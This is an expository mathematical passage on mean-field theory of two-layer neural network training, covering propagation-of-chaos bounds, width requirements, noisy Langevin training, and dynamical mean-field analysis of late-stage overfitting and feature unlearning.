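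### Neurons as interacting particles

With mean-field scaling and $\gamma=1$, the output is an average over neurons. Let $\theta_n=(a_n,w_n)$ collect the weights of neuron $n$, and let $\sigma(x;\theta)=a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)$ be its contribution. The loss in this section is the mean squared error over the whole data distribution, which expands to

$$R=\mathbb E\big[(y-f(x))^2\big]=\mathbb E[y^2]+\frac2N\sum_{n}V(\theta_n)+\frac1{N^2}\sum_{n,m}U(\theta_n,\theta_m),$$

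$$V(\theta)=-\mathbb E[y\,\sigma(x;\theta)],\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E[\sigma(x;\theta)\,\sigma(x;\theta')].$$

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treat this expression as the energy of $N$ particles. The potential $V$ pulls each neuron towards weights whose activations match the labels, and $U$ pushes apart neurons with similar activations. Gradient flow on $R/2$ with learning rate $N$ gives

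$$\frac{d\theta_n}{dt}=-\nabla\Psi(\theta_n;\hat\rho_t),\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta'),$$

where $\hat\rho_t$ is the distribution that puts mass $1/N$ on each neuron.

To find how the distribution evolves, take any smooth function $g$ and differentiate its average over the neurons:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac1N\sum_n g(\theta_n)=-\frac1N\sum_n\nabla g(\theta_n)\cdot\nabla\Psi(\theta_n;\hat\rho_t).$$

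If the neurons have a density $\rho_t$, the right-hand side is $-\int\nabla g\cdot\nabla\Psi\,\rho_t\,d\theta$. Integration by parts moves the derivative away from $g$, and since the result holds for every $g$,

$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

The width $N$ does not appear in this equation. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) showed that under gradient flow the $N$ point masses of a finite network also solve it. A finite network therefore differs from the limit only in its starting point, which is $N$ random draws from the initial density instead of the full density. How long the limit remains accurate depends on how much the equation amplifies this initial difference.

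Chizat and Bach proved that if the starting distributions converge as $N\to\infty$, the whole training paths converge to the unique solution of the mean-field equation, but their theorem gives no rate. Mei and colleagues showed that the equation describes stochastic gradient descent well when every step uses a fresh example, $N$ is much larger than $D$, and the step size is much smaller than $1/D$. If the equation's solution reaches a low loss in a time that does not grow with $D$, a number of examples proportional to $D$ is enough, however wide the network is.

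The mean-field equation can also be easier to solve than the finite system. In one example from Mei and colleagues, the inputs come from two normally distributed classes in 40 dimensions, both with mean zero but with standard deviations of 1.8 and 0.2. Rotating the inputs doesn't change the problem, so a density that starts rotationally symmetric stays symmetric, and only the lengths of the weight vectors matter. This reduces the equation to one variable. The reduction isn't exact for a finite network, because no finite set of neurons has this symmetry exactly. The numerical solution of the reduced equation closely matched the histogram of lengths in a trained network of 800 neurons.

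The loss is a convex function of $\rho$, but this does not ensure that training reaches the minimum. Neurons move continuously, so if they form two separate groups, the share of neurons in each group cannot change while the groups stay apart, and training can get stuck above the minimum. Chizat and Bach showed that if the infinitely wide network converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided that a neuron's contribution scales with its output weight (or with all its weights, as for ReLU) and the initial neurons are spread widely enough. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, so it is useful for a finite network only if the network stays close to the limit long enough for the limit to approach the minimum.

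### Pairing each neuron with an independent copy

In the physics of particle systems, "chaos" means that the particles are independent. More precisely than the earlier description, propagation of chaos means that as $N\to\infty$, any fixed number of neurons still behave at time $t$ like independent draws from $\rho_t$. Weak propagation of chaos requires only that averages over neurons, such as the network's output, converge.

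The standard proof gives every neuron $\theta_n$ a copy $\bar\theta_n$. Both start at the same point, but the copy moves with the velocity that the infinite-width distribution $\rho_t$ would produce. The copies do not affect one another, so they remain exactly independent. Write $v(\theta;\rho)=-\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)$ for the velocity, $\bar\rho_t$ for the distribution of the $N$ copies, and $\Delta_n=\theta_n-\bar\theta_n$ for the deviation. Then

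$$\frac{d\Delta_n}{dt}=\big[v(\theta_n;\hat\rho_t)-v(\bar\theta_n;\bar\rho_t)\big]+\big[v(\bar\theta_n;\bar\rho_t)-v(\bar\theta_n;\rho_t)\big].$$

The second bracket compares an average over $N$ independent copies with its expected value, so it is of order $1/\sqrt N$. The first bracket is the effect of deviations that already exist. If the velocity has a finite Lipschitz constant, this bracket is at most $\tfrac K2\delta$ for some constant $K$, where $\delta$ is the root mean square of the deviations. Hence

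$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\le\frac K2\,\delta+\frac{c}{\sqrt N}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \delta(t)^2\le\frac{4c^2}{K^2}\,\frac{e^{Kt}}{N}.$$

The step on the right uses Grönwall's inequality. The squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks is also of order $e^{Kt}/N$.

For fixed $t$, this agrees with the $1/N$ variances of the previous section. But if $K=1$, the required width grows tenfold every 2.3 units of time. If the other constants are also 1, a squared error of 0.01 requires about 2 million neurons at $t=10$ and about 50 billion at $t=20$.

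### Targets that take a long time to find

Exponential growth matters because training in high dimension often takes a long time. A standard example is the single-index model, in which the label depends on the input only through one direction, $y=g(w^*\cdot x)$. The inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 in each coordinate, and the neurons' weight vectors have length 1. The information exponent $k$ is the lowest positive degree in the Hermite expansion of $g$. A larger $k$ means a weaker signal for a neuron that does not yet point towards $w^*$.

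Let $\alpha=w\cdot w^*$ be a neuron's alignment with the target direction. In $D$ dimensions a random neuron starts with $\alpha$ of about $1/\sqrt D$. While $\alpha$ is small it grows, up to constants, according to

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\alpha^{k-1}.$$

For $k=2$, the neuron's alignment grows exponentially and the search takes a time of order $\ln D$. For $k=4$, the alignment takes a time of about $D/2$ to reach order one. With $D=100$ this is $t\approx50$, at which the bound $e^{Kt}/N$ with $K=1$ requires $5\times10^{23}$ neurons.

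Until recently, quantitative bounds for general two-layer networks held only up to times of order $\ln D$. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) extended them to times that grow like a power of $D$.

### The fluctuation equation

Their starting point is a more precise version of the equation for $\Delta_n$. To first order in the deviations,

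$$\frac{d\Delta_n}{dt}=A_n(t)\,\Delta_n-\frac1N\sum_{m=1}^N H_{nm}(t)\,\Delta_m+\varepsilon_n(t).$$

The source $\varepsilon_n$ contains the sampling noise of order $1/\sqrt N$, an error of order $1/\sqrt P$ from the finite training set, and terms quadratic in the deviations. The matrix $A_n$, which Glasgow and colleagues call the local Hessian, is the derivative of a neuron's velocity with respect to its own position. Apart from corrections for the fixed length of the weights, it is minus the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$. The deviation between a neuron and its copy shrinks in a valley of $\Psi$, where both move towards the same point, and grows near a saddle or a ridge.

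The interaction term comes from the effect of the other neurons' deviations on the network's errors. For neurons without output weights,

$$H_{nm}=\mathbb E\big[\varphi'(\bar w_n\cdot x)\,\varphi'(\bar w_m\cdot x)\,xx^\top\big],$$

again up to the length correction, and therefore

$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{n,m}\Delta_n\cdot H_{nm}\Delta_m=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac1N\sum_n\varphi'(\bar w_n\cdot x)\,x\cdot\Delta_n\Big)^2\Big].$$

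The right-hand side is the mean squared change in the output that the deviations cause. It is never negative, so the interaction on its own can only reduce the root mean square deviation. For example, if the neurons have jointly drifted so that the output is too large, gradient descent pushes the output down again.

Grönwall's inequality bounds every deviation as if it grew at the fastest rate found anywhere in the network at any time, and it doesn't account for the damping or the differences between neurons. In the single-index model, neurons escape from the region of small $\alpha$ at very different times, and each one amplifies errors strongly only while it escapes.

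How much a single neuron amplifies an error follows from the growth law. The derivative of the velocity $\alpha^{k-1}$ is $(k-1)\alpha^{k-2}$, which is $k-1$ times $\frac1\alpha\frac{d\alpha}{dt}$. A small deviation at time $s$ has therefore grown by time $t$ by the factor

$$\Big(\frac{\alpha(t)}{\alpha(s)}\Big)^{k-1}.$$

For $k=4$ and $D=100$, a typical neuron's deviation grows by a factor of 1,000 as $\alpha$ goes from $0.1$ to $1$. Grönwall's inequality gives a factor of more than $10^{64}$, because it uses the steepest slope of $\alpha^3$ on this range, which is 3, for the full 50 units of time. The neuron spends most of that time at small $\alpha$, where both the velocity and its derivative are small.

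### Two conditions for a polynomial width

Even if each neuron amplifies deviations only polynomially, the total deviation could grow exponentially, because the interaction can pass deviations from one neuron to another. Suppose one neuron escapes early, amplifies its deviation a thousandfold and shifts a second neuron that has yet to escape. The second neuron then amplifies that shift another thousandfold and shifts a third, and so on.

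The stability condition of Glasgow and colleagues rules out such chains. It requires that, for a training time $T$, a deviation in any one neuron affects the neurons that have not yet come close to their final positions by at most about $1/T$ on average, even after those neurons amplify it. In high dimension the condition is plausible because most of these neurons are nearly perpendicular to one another and hardly interact.

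The second condition concerns neurons near the end of their path. The target must be a network with finitely many neurons, called teacher neurons, and $\Psi$ must be strongly convex around each one, so that nearby neurons move toward it. The required convexity may weaken in proportion to the infinite network's remaining error.

Even in this setting, the average size of the neurons' deviations from their copies can increase at first. Suppose all neurons have reached the same teacher neuron, and a fraction $p<1/2$ of them are displaced by the same small amount. The interaction pushes every neuron back at a rate of $p$ times this displacement, which moves the displaced neurons toward their copies but moves the others away from theirs. Glasgow and colleagues therefore add a second quantity that measures collective displacements to the average size, and show that the interaction does not make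 the sum grow.

Under these conditions, together with symmetry assumptions on the teacher neurons, the squared output error grows polynomially in $t$ and falls as $1/N$. Glasgow and colleagues verify the conditions for single-index models with $k\ge4$, in which the activation is an even polynomial that also generates the labels. The infinite network reaches any fixed error in time of order $D^{(k-2)/2}$, and a finite network follows it until then if $N\ge D^{13k}$ and $P\ge D^{11k}$.

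These powers are much too large for practical use. With $k=4$ the width is $D^{52}$, or $10^{104}$ neurons at $D=100$, far more than the exponential bound gives in the same example. The exponential bound exceeds this width only once $D$ reaches about 700.

Simulations suggest that far smaller widths suffice. Glasgow and colleagues started each network from a subset of the neurons of a much wider one, to compare the neurons one by one. In every example with 32 input dimensions and at least 4,096 neurons, the squared output error fell at least as fast as $1/N$. This error also decreased almost steadily during training, while the neurons' own deviations grew roughly linearly in time. The examples included targets that violate the convexity, stability or symmetry conditions. Glasgow and colleagues looked for a target on which propagation of chaos fails and found none, though they did not systematically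 vary $D$.

### When the limit's loss falls quickly

The convexity condition excludes targets that require a continuous distribution of neurons, and the 2025 theorem covers training only up to a finite time. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, remove both restrictions under a different assumption, which concerns only the infinite network's loss curve. Let $R(t)$ now be that network's excess loss, the mean squared difference between its output and the best possible prediction $f^*$.

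The local Hessian is an average of errors times second derivatives of the activation,

$$A_n(t)=\mathbb E\big[(f^*(x)-f_t(x))\,\varphi''(\bar w_n\cdot x)\,xx^\top\big],$$

so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most $C\sqrt{R(t)}$ for some constant $C$. As the infinite network fits the target, the amplification fades. Over the whole of training, deviations grow by at most the factor

$$e^{CS},\qquad S=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{R(t)}\,dt.$$

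If the loss falls like $t^{-c}$, the integrand falls like $t^{-c/2}$, and $S$ is finite exactly when $c>2$.

The sampling noise still acts at every moment, so this argument only bounds the deviations by a multiple of $t/\sqrt N$. They may really keep growing, since the $N$ neurons cannot reproduce the limit exactly and the difference keeps pushing them. The output is better behaved. Consider a direction in weight space in which the interaction has the small eigenvalue $\lambda$. The noise reaches the neurons through the same gradients that determine how the neurons affect the output, so its push in this direction is at most about $\sqrt{\lambda/N}$. The deviation $X$ then obeys

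$$\frac{dX}{dt}=-\lambda X+\sqrt{\lambda/N},\qquad X\to\frac1{\sqrt{\lambda N}},$$

and changes the output by $\sqrt\lambda\,X\to1/\sqrt N$. With $N=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the deviation reaches 1, as large as the weight vector itself, while the output is off by only 0.01. Propagation of chaos can thus hold for the outputs at all times even if it fails for individual neurons.

The quadratic terms limit how long this linear analysis applies. Deviations of size $t/\sqrt N$ contribute terms of size $t^2/N$, which add up to about $t^3/N$. This total stays below the noise level $1/\sqrt N$ until $t\approx N^{1/6}$. After that, Glasgow and Bruna use the fact that gradient flow never increases the finite network's loss. At $t\approx N^{1/6}$ the finite and infinite networks have nearly the same output, and the infinite network's loss is about $N^{-c/6}$. From then on, both losses remain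 at or below about this level, so both outputs stay close to $f^*$ and therefore to each other.

The squared output error is consequently of order $N^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}$ at all times, up to factors that depend on $D$ and on logarithms of $N$. For a loss curve $R(t)=(1+t)^{-c}$, and with all other constants set to 1, the theorem gives:

| Decay exponent $c$ | $S$ | Squared output error at all times | Neurons for an error of 0.01 |
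|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | $N^{-0.42}$ | 63,000 |
| 3 | 2 | $N^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 | $N^{-2/3}$ | 1,000 |
| 6 | 0.5 | $N^{-1}$ | 100 |

The proven constants are much larger. For a loss that falls like $t^{-c}$ after an initial search of length $B$, the theorem replaces $1/N$ with

$$\frac{D}{N}\,\exp\Big(20\,C\Big(B+\frac{c}{c-2}\Big)\Big).$$

For $c=6$ and the smallest permitted values, $B=C=1$, the exponential factor is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. The theorem therefore shows how the required width scales, but not which networks are wide enough in practice.

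The required width grows exponentially with the search time $B$. If $B$ is of order $\ln D$, as for single-index models with $k=2$, the exponential becomes a power of $D$, and a width polynomial in $D$ suffices for all training times. If $B$ is a power of $D$, as for $k\ge4$, the required width is exponential in a power of $D$. The 2025 theorem covers some of these long searches, but only up to a finite time and only for targets made of finitely many neurons. No current theorem covers both a long search and a slow final convergence to a continuous distribution of neurons.

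Similar bounds hold for the number of samples $P$ and the step size, so polynomially many samples and gradient steps are also enough. With fewer samples, a network that reuses its data can overfit late in training, which the next section covers. In 2020 Chen and colleagues, whose central limit theorem appeared above, had already used the decay of the loss to control the fluctuations for all time. But they let $N\to\infty$ before $t\to\infty$, which removes the quadratic terms and gives no guarantee for a given finite width.

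### How fast does the loss really fall?

Glasgow and Bruna tested the assumption on four single-index targets of differing smoothness, all of which an infinitely wide ReLU network can represent. They approximated the infinite network with one of 32,768 neurons. With 128 input dimensions, the running integral of $\sqrt{R}$ levelled off for all four targets by $t=512$. With two input dimensions, it kept growing for the least smooth target.

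The failure in two dimensions agrees with a 2026 calculation by Chizat and colleagues for a closely related problem. The loss there eventually falls like $t^{-(s+1)}$, where $s$ measures the smoothness of the target's distribution of neurons. The least smooth target has $s=1$, so its loss decays like $t^{-2}$, which is exactly the borderline. Glasgow and Bruna can still prove a bound in the borderline case, but the exponent of $N$ then depends on $C$ and may be very small. Their theorem also requires a smoother activation than ReLU, so the experiments test the decay of the loss and not the theorem.

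In a second set of experiments, they solved the density equation directly on a sphere in three dimensions. Smooth targets met the condition, but a singular target, whose neurons are concentrated instead of spread out, did not. The infinite network still converged to the global minimum for that target.

Requiring the loss to decay faster than $t^{-2}$ is a strong condition. Glasgow and Bruna point out that the loss falls more slowly in many practical tasks, as in the empirical scaling laws of large models. The condition also implies that an infinite network can represent the target exactly. Glasgow and Bruna do not know whether propagation of chaos can fail when the loss falls more slowly.

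### Adding noise to training

Another way to control deviations for all time is to add random noise to every update, which gives mean-field Langevin dynamics. In the version of Mei and colleagues, each step also shrinks the weights slightly, at rate $\lambda$. The density equation gains a diffusion term,

$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot\Big(\rho_t\,\nabla\big(\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)+\tfrac\lambda2|\theta|^2\big)\Big)+\frac1\beta\,\nabla^2\rho_t,$$

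where a large $\beta$ means weak noise. Training then minimizes the free energy

$$\frac12R(\rho)+\frac\lambda2\int|\theta|^2\rho(d\theta)-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Entropy}(\rho).$$

Separate groups of neurons can trap noiseless training, but not noisy training, because the loss is convex in $\rho$ and diffusion lets neurons reach every region. Mei and colleagues proved in 2018 that the density converges to the minimizer of the free energy in a number of steps that does not depend on $N$.

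Diffusion also weakens the neurons' dependence on their starting points, so old deviations fade. Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu proved in 2022 that the finite-width error stays of order $1/N$ at all times, without the factor $e^{Kt}$. Their proof relies on a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, whose constant measures how quickly the noisy dynamics settle.

This constant usually becomes exponentially worse as the noise gets weaker, but the noise has to be weak for the loss to be low. If a neuron must cross a barrier of height 1 in the landscape, for example, the typical waiting time grows like $e^{\beta}$, which is 22,000 at $\beta=10$ and about 500 million at $\beta=20$. The Grönwall bound has the same exponential factor, and Glasgow and colleagues therefore conclude that relying on noise often moves this factor from the number of neurons to the training time.

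*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* avoids the logarithmic Sobolev constant. In noisy training with weight decay, the distribution of the weights stays close enough to the initial distribution that averages over the initial weights bound averages over the weights during training. This keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) away from zero, although the weights need not stay near their starting values. The expected training loss then falls exponentially, at a rate independent of the noise level, to a floor that the noise determines. The required width grows at least like $P^2$, up to logarithms. But the theorem bounds only the loss and does not show that the network follows its mean-field limit.

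### Where a finite network cannot follow

Some limits on how long the mean-field description holds come from the training dynamics, not from weak proofs. In the theorems of 2025, the neurons' weight vectors have a fixed length. Glasgow and colleagues describe what can happen without this constraint when the activation is homogeneous, meaning that scaling the weights scales the output by a power of the same factor. An infinite network contains a tiny fraction of neurons that start well aligned with the target direction. These neurons can grow exponentially in size until they dominate the output, so the infinite network learns in a time of order $D^{(k-2)/k}$. A network of polynomial width has no such neurons and needs a time of order $D^{(k-2)/2}$.

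For $k=4$ and $D=10{,}000$, these times are of order 100 and 10,000. The lucky neurons need an initial alignment of about 0.1, which is ten standard deviations and occurs in roughly one neuron out of $10^{23}$. The infinite-width limit is then correct, but it describes no network that could be built. Training the output weights without a bound on their size can have the same effect. Glasgow and Bruna show that the hidden weights stay bounded when the loss falls fast enough for $S$ to be finite, and they expect their theorem to extend to trained output weights.

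A second obstacle arises if a constant fraction of the neurons passes exponentially close to a saddle point. These neurons' deviations then grow exponentially before the neurons leave the saddle, so we cannot expect polynomially many neurons to suffice. Glasgow and colleagues speculate that a very small amount of noise might help.

Other limits hold under any choice of scaling. Glasgow and Bruna cite a 2020 result by Goel and colleagues, which gives superpolynomial lower bounds for learning some one-hidden-layer networks by gradient descent. The theorem of Chizat and Bach may still guarantee that the infinite network fits such a target if it converges. But a finite network with polynomially many neurons, samples and steps cannot fit the target, so either the infinite network takes superpolynomially long or the finite network departs from the infinite one.

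### More than one hidden layer

With several hidden layers, each neuron in the second hidden layer has $N$ incoming weights, so it no longer moves as a particle with a fixed number of weights. The simplest generalization, dividing by $N$ in every layer, also fails if the initial weights are independent with mean zero. The input to a neuron in the second hidden layer is then an average of $N$ terms with random signs, which vanishes like $1/\sqrt N$, so all neurons in that layer start out alike. The scaling behind dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) avoids this by dividing by $\sqrt N$ between hidden layers, but it introduces the response functions described earlier.

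*Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2019) formulated a limit for deeper networks. Nguyen and Pham later made it rigorous and studied global convergence for three-layer networks. They also analysed the fluctuations around the limit for long training times, but only as $N\to\infty$, without a bound for a given width. *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) treats the intermediate case in which some layers are not trained.

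Polynomial width is known to be enough for the mean-field limit to describe training for a polynomially long time in one special case. Ren, Zhou and Ge proved this in 2023 for a deeper network with a narrow middle layer, trained on a symmetric target. Glasgow and Bruna leave open whether their argument extends to residual networks and transformers.

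## What if width, samples and input dimension all grow and the data are reused?

The results so far assume either fixed training inputs or so many samples that training follows the expected loss. In practice, networks are usually trained on the same samples many times and often have more weights than samples, so the random draw of the data matters as much as the random initial weights. Suppose the number of training samples $P$, the input dimension $D$ and the width $N$ all grow while $P/(ND)$ stays fixed. A two-layer network then follows its mean-field limit at first. Calculations from statistical physics predict that it leaves this limit after a time of order $N$, fits the noise in its training data and loses the features it had learned.

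### Averaging over the data

Physicists call the theory behind this prediction dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) too, but here the random matrix contains the inputs instead of the initial weights, and $P$ and $D$ go to infinity in a fixed ratio.

A single neuron shows how this works. Let each input $x_i$ have $D$ independent standard normal coordinates, let $h_i=w\cdot x_i$ be the neuron's preactivation, and let $g_i$ be the derivative of sample $i$'s loss with respect to $h_i$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

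$$w(t+1)=w(t)-\frac{\eta}{P}\sum_{i=1}^P g_i(t)\,x_i.$$

The update contains a multiple of $x_i$. Since $|x_i|^2\approx D$, this term changes $h_i$ by $-(\eta D/P)\,g_i$. The neuron's response to a new input contains no such term, so training and test errors differ.

Suppose, for example, that the labels are pure noise with variance 1, the neuron is linear and starts at zero, and $P=2D$. After one gradient step with $\eta=1/2$ on half the squared error, the output on training input $i$ is $y_i/4$ plus a random number with variance $1/8$. The mean squared error is $(3/4)^2+1/8\approx0.69$ on the training set and $1+1/8=1.125$ on new inputs.

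Over many steps, these self-influences accumulate. The DMFT equations follow one typical sample and one typical coordinate of the weight vector, multiplied by $\sqrt D$ so that it is of order one:

$$h(t)=u(t)-\frac{\eta D}{P}\sum_{s<t}R_w(t,s)\,g(s),$$

$$w(t+1)=w(t)-\eta\Big[\sum_{s\le t}R_g(t,s)\,w(s)+R_g^*(t)\,w^*\Big]+\eta\,q(t).$$

The labels depend on the inputs through $h^*=w^*\cdot x$, and $w^*$ in the second line is a coordinate of this target direction. The Gaussian processes $u$ and $q$ have covariances $\langle w(t)w(s)\rangle$ and $\frac DP\langle g(t)g(s)\rangle$, and the covariance of $u(t)$ with $h^*$ is $\langle w(t)w^*\rangle$. The response functions are

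$$R_w(t,s)=\frac1\eta\Big\langle\frac{\partial w(t)}{\partial q(s)}\Big\rangle,\qquad R_g(t,s)=\Big\langle\frac{\partial g(t)}{\partial u(s)}\Big\rangle,\qquad R^*_g(t)=\Big\langle\frac{\partial g(t)}{\partial h^*}\Big\rangle.$$

The sum in the first line is a memory term that describes the sample's own past influence. In the second line, $R_g^*$ measures the pull towards the target direction, and $q$ is the noise from having finitely many samples. As $P/D$ goes to infinity, the memory term and the noise disappear, and training follows the expected loss.

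The kernels that must concentrate are therefore correlations between weights, or between loss derivatives, at two times. For $N$ neurons they are $N\times N$ matrices. Their equations can be solved without iteration, unlike those for deep networks, because the kernels at each step depend only on earlier steps.

### What is proved over a fixed number of steps

Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, proved equations of this kind for a broad class of gradient-based algorithms. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) extended the results to stochastic gradients, momentum and inputs with correlated coordinates. Physicists usually derive the equations with the cavity method, which involves calculating how the system changes when one sample or coordinate is added. Dandi, Gamarnik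 and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method*, turned that argument into a proof.

These results hold for a fixed number of steps or a fixed time horizon, and the number of neurons stays fixed as $P$ and $D$ grow.

Panahi (2026), in *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*, studied training on data from a mixture of normal distributions, as in a simple classification problem. Panahi constructed a surrogate process in which independent noise replaces the data matrix, and proved that at every finite $P$ and $D$ this process has exactly the same distribution as a slightly perturbed version of training.

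As $P$ and $D$ grow, the perturbation vanishes, which proves the DMFT limit for a fixed number of steps and neurons. The proof requires update rules with bounded slopes and assumes without proof that the kernels of the limiting process concentrate.

Panahi conjectures that one can remove the perturbation at finite size by setting one of its parameters to the imaginary unit. The resulting corrections to DMFT include kernel fluctuations of about $1/\sqrt P$ and shifts in the averages of about $1/P$. For one neuron with a smoothed ReLU and $P=D=2{,}000$, the predicted fluctuations were close to those in 100,000 simulated runs, but the method was inaccurate for the exact ReLU. Panahi expects that DMFT may fail when the number of neurons or training steps grows in proportion to $P$, because the higher-order corrections then dominate.

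### A two-layer network with as many weights as samples

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied the case where the width and the training time grow too. They let $P$ and $D$ go to infinity first and $N$ afterwards, with $P/(ND)$ fixed. Their network is the mean-field network of the previous section, with weight vectors $w_n$ of length 1 and output weights $a_n$ that all start at the same value $a_0$. Gradient flow trains both layers on the same $P$ samples throughout. The labels follow a single-index model with target direction $w^*$, plus noise of standard deviation $\tau$. Most of their examples use $P/(ND)=0.3$, which for $N=100$ and $D=200$ gives 6,000 samples for 20,000 hidden weights.

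Montanari and Urbani used a Gaussian approximation to make the equations tractable for large $N$. They replaced the error on each sample, $y_i-f(x_i)$, which is a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. For given weights, this changes the training loss but not the test error, which depends only on the mean and covariance. Their DMFT is exact for the Gaussian model and approximate for the network. In simulations with stochastic gradient descent, real two-layer networks followed its predictions closely.

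Two functions describe the covariances. The first, $\psi(q)$, is the average product of the activations of two neurons whose weight vectors have inner product $q$. The second, $\hat\psi(\alpha)$, is the average product of the target and the activation of a neuron with alignment $\alpha=w\cdot w^*$. All output weights start equal, so the neurons stay statistically identical and the DMFT reduces to a few functions of time, with $N$ as a parameter.

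**Times of order one.** As $N\to\infty$ at fixed $t$, the equations reduce to the mean-field limit of the previous section. With learning rate $N$, as there, this is

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=a(1-\alpha^2)\big[\hat\psi'(\alpha)-a\,\alpha\,\psi'(\alpha^2)\big],\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\hat\psi(\alpha)-a\,\psi(\alpha^2).$$

Training and test error agree. In Montanari and Urbani's main example, the target function equals the activation and $\psi(q)=\hat\psi(q)=0.9q+q^3/6$. Both $a$ and $\alpha$ then tend to 1, so every neuron points along $w^*$. With $\tau=0.3$, the mean squared error falls from 1.16 to 0.09, the variance of the label noise and the lowest possible test error.

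**Times between 1 and $N$.** The network stays close to this solution, with corrections of order $1/N$ that grow linearly in time:

$$a(t)\approx1+a_*\frac tN,\qquad \alpha(t)\approx1-\frac{\psi(1)}{\psi'(1)}\,a_*\frac tN,\qquad a_*>0.$$

The output weights grow while the neurons turn away from the target direction. These changes cancel in the product $a\psi(\alpha)$, which measures how much of the target the network reproduces, so the test error barely changes even though the features have started to degrade. In the example, $\psi(1)/\psi'(1)=0.76$.

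At times of order $N$ and beyond, the output weights grow to order $\sqrt N$, and the alignment falls to order $1/\sqrt N$. The training error goes to zero, so the network also fits the noise, while the test error rises. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". In their numerical solutions, $a\alpha$ remains close to 1, which is just enough to reproduce the linear part of the target. The learned nonlinear part shrinks to zero like $a\alpha^3$.

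The final test error in the example is about

$$\tau^2+\big(1+\hat a^2\big)\big(\psi(1)-\psi'(0)\big),\qquad \hat a=\frac{a}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $\psi(1)-\psi'(0)=0.17$ is the variance of the target's nonlinear part, which the network no longer represents. The $\hat a^2$ term is the noise from $N$ neurons that now point in different directions. Since $\hat a^2$ ends below 0.26, the test error ends between 0.26 and 0.30, roughly three times its minimum.

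### Why the mean-field equation misses the last stage

The same self-influence that separated training and test error for one neuron also acts here. At time $s$, the error on sample $i$ moves a neuron along $x_i$. If the error is still there at a later time $t$, this earlier movement makes the neuron's activation correlate with it, and gradient flow increases the output weight. The equation for $a$ therefore contains the term

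$$\frac DP\int_0^t C_e(t,s)\,a(s)\,\psi'\big(C(t,s)\big)\,R(t,s)\,ds,$$

where $C_e$ is the correlation between training errors at the two times, $C$ the overlap of a neuron's weight vector with its earlier self, and $R$ its response to an earlier push. (A similar term comes from the other neurons.) Once the network has learned the target, the remaining errors are mostly label noise. This noise is the same at every time, so $C_e$ stays near $\tau^2$.

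The factor $D/P$ is of order $1/N$ when $P/(ND)$ is fixed, so at any fixed time the term containing it vanishes as $N\to\infty$, and the mean-field equation omits it. Over a time of order $N$, however, such terms add up to a change of order one.

Fitting the noise takes so long because the output weights must first grow. An older theorem by Bartlett implies that a network of this form can fit noise of standard deviation $\tau$ only if its average output weight is at least of order $\tau\sqrt N$, and the weights start at order one.

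Montanari and Urbani proved two parts of this picture for the original network, without the Gaussian approximation. First, the output weights grow at most linearly in time, which for bounded activations implies

$$\text{test error}-\text{training error}\;\le\;C\,\frac{(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt N}$$

for constants $C$ and $a_1$. Overfitting therefore cannot begin before a time of order $N^{1/4}$. Second, the network tracks the mean-field equations up to a time of order $(\ln N)^{1/3}$. With $N=10{,}000$ and all constants set to 1, the proofs cover tracking until $t\approx2$ and the absence of overfitting until $t\approx10$, while DMFT predicts that both last until $t\approx10{,}000$.

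The third stage is unproven. It rests on numerical solutions of the DMFT equations, simulations, and the assumption that the linear growth of the corrections continues up to $t\approx N$.

### Pure noise and large initial output weights

When the labels are pure noise, the network first learns to output zero. The hidden weights move substantially by $t\approx\sqrt N$, but the training error hardly changes until $t\approx N$, when the output weights $a$ reach order $\sqrt N$. The curves for different widths nearly coincide when $a/\sqrt N$ is plotted against $t/N$.

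During this last stage, $\hat a=a/\sqrt N$ changes slowly while everything else adjusts quickly. At each moment, the training error is close to the value it would reach if $\hat a$ were held fixed. Montanari and Urbani could not determine whether the difference vanishes as $N\to\infty$.

A network can also start with output weights of order $\sqrt N$, which amounts to neural tangent kernel (NTK) scaling. By a time of order $1/N$ it has learned the best linear approximation of the target, as the frozen kernel predicts. By $t\approx1$ the hidden weights have moved by order one, so the kernel does not stay frozen with this many samples. But the weights move perpendicular to $w^*$ and learn nothing useful. If $\hat a$ starts above a threshold, the network fits its training data during this stage. Otherwise $\hat a$ grows until the network fits the data at $t\approx N$. This network never reaches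 the low test error of the network that started with small output weights.

### The order of the limits

In the main example, taking the width to infinity before the time gives a different network from letting the time go to infinity first:

| Limit | Output weight $a$ | Alignment $\alpha$ | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N\to\infty$, then $t\to\infty$ | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
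| $t\to\infty$, then $N\to\infty$ | order $\sqrt N$ | order $1/\sqrt N$ | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

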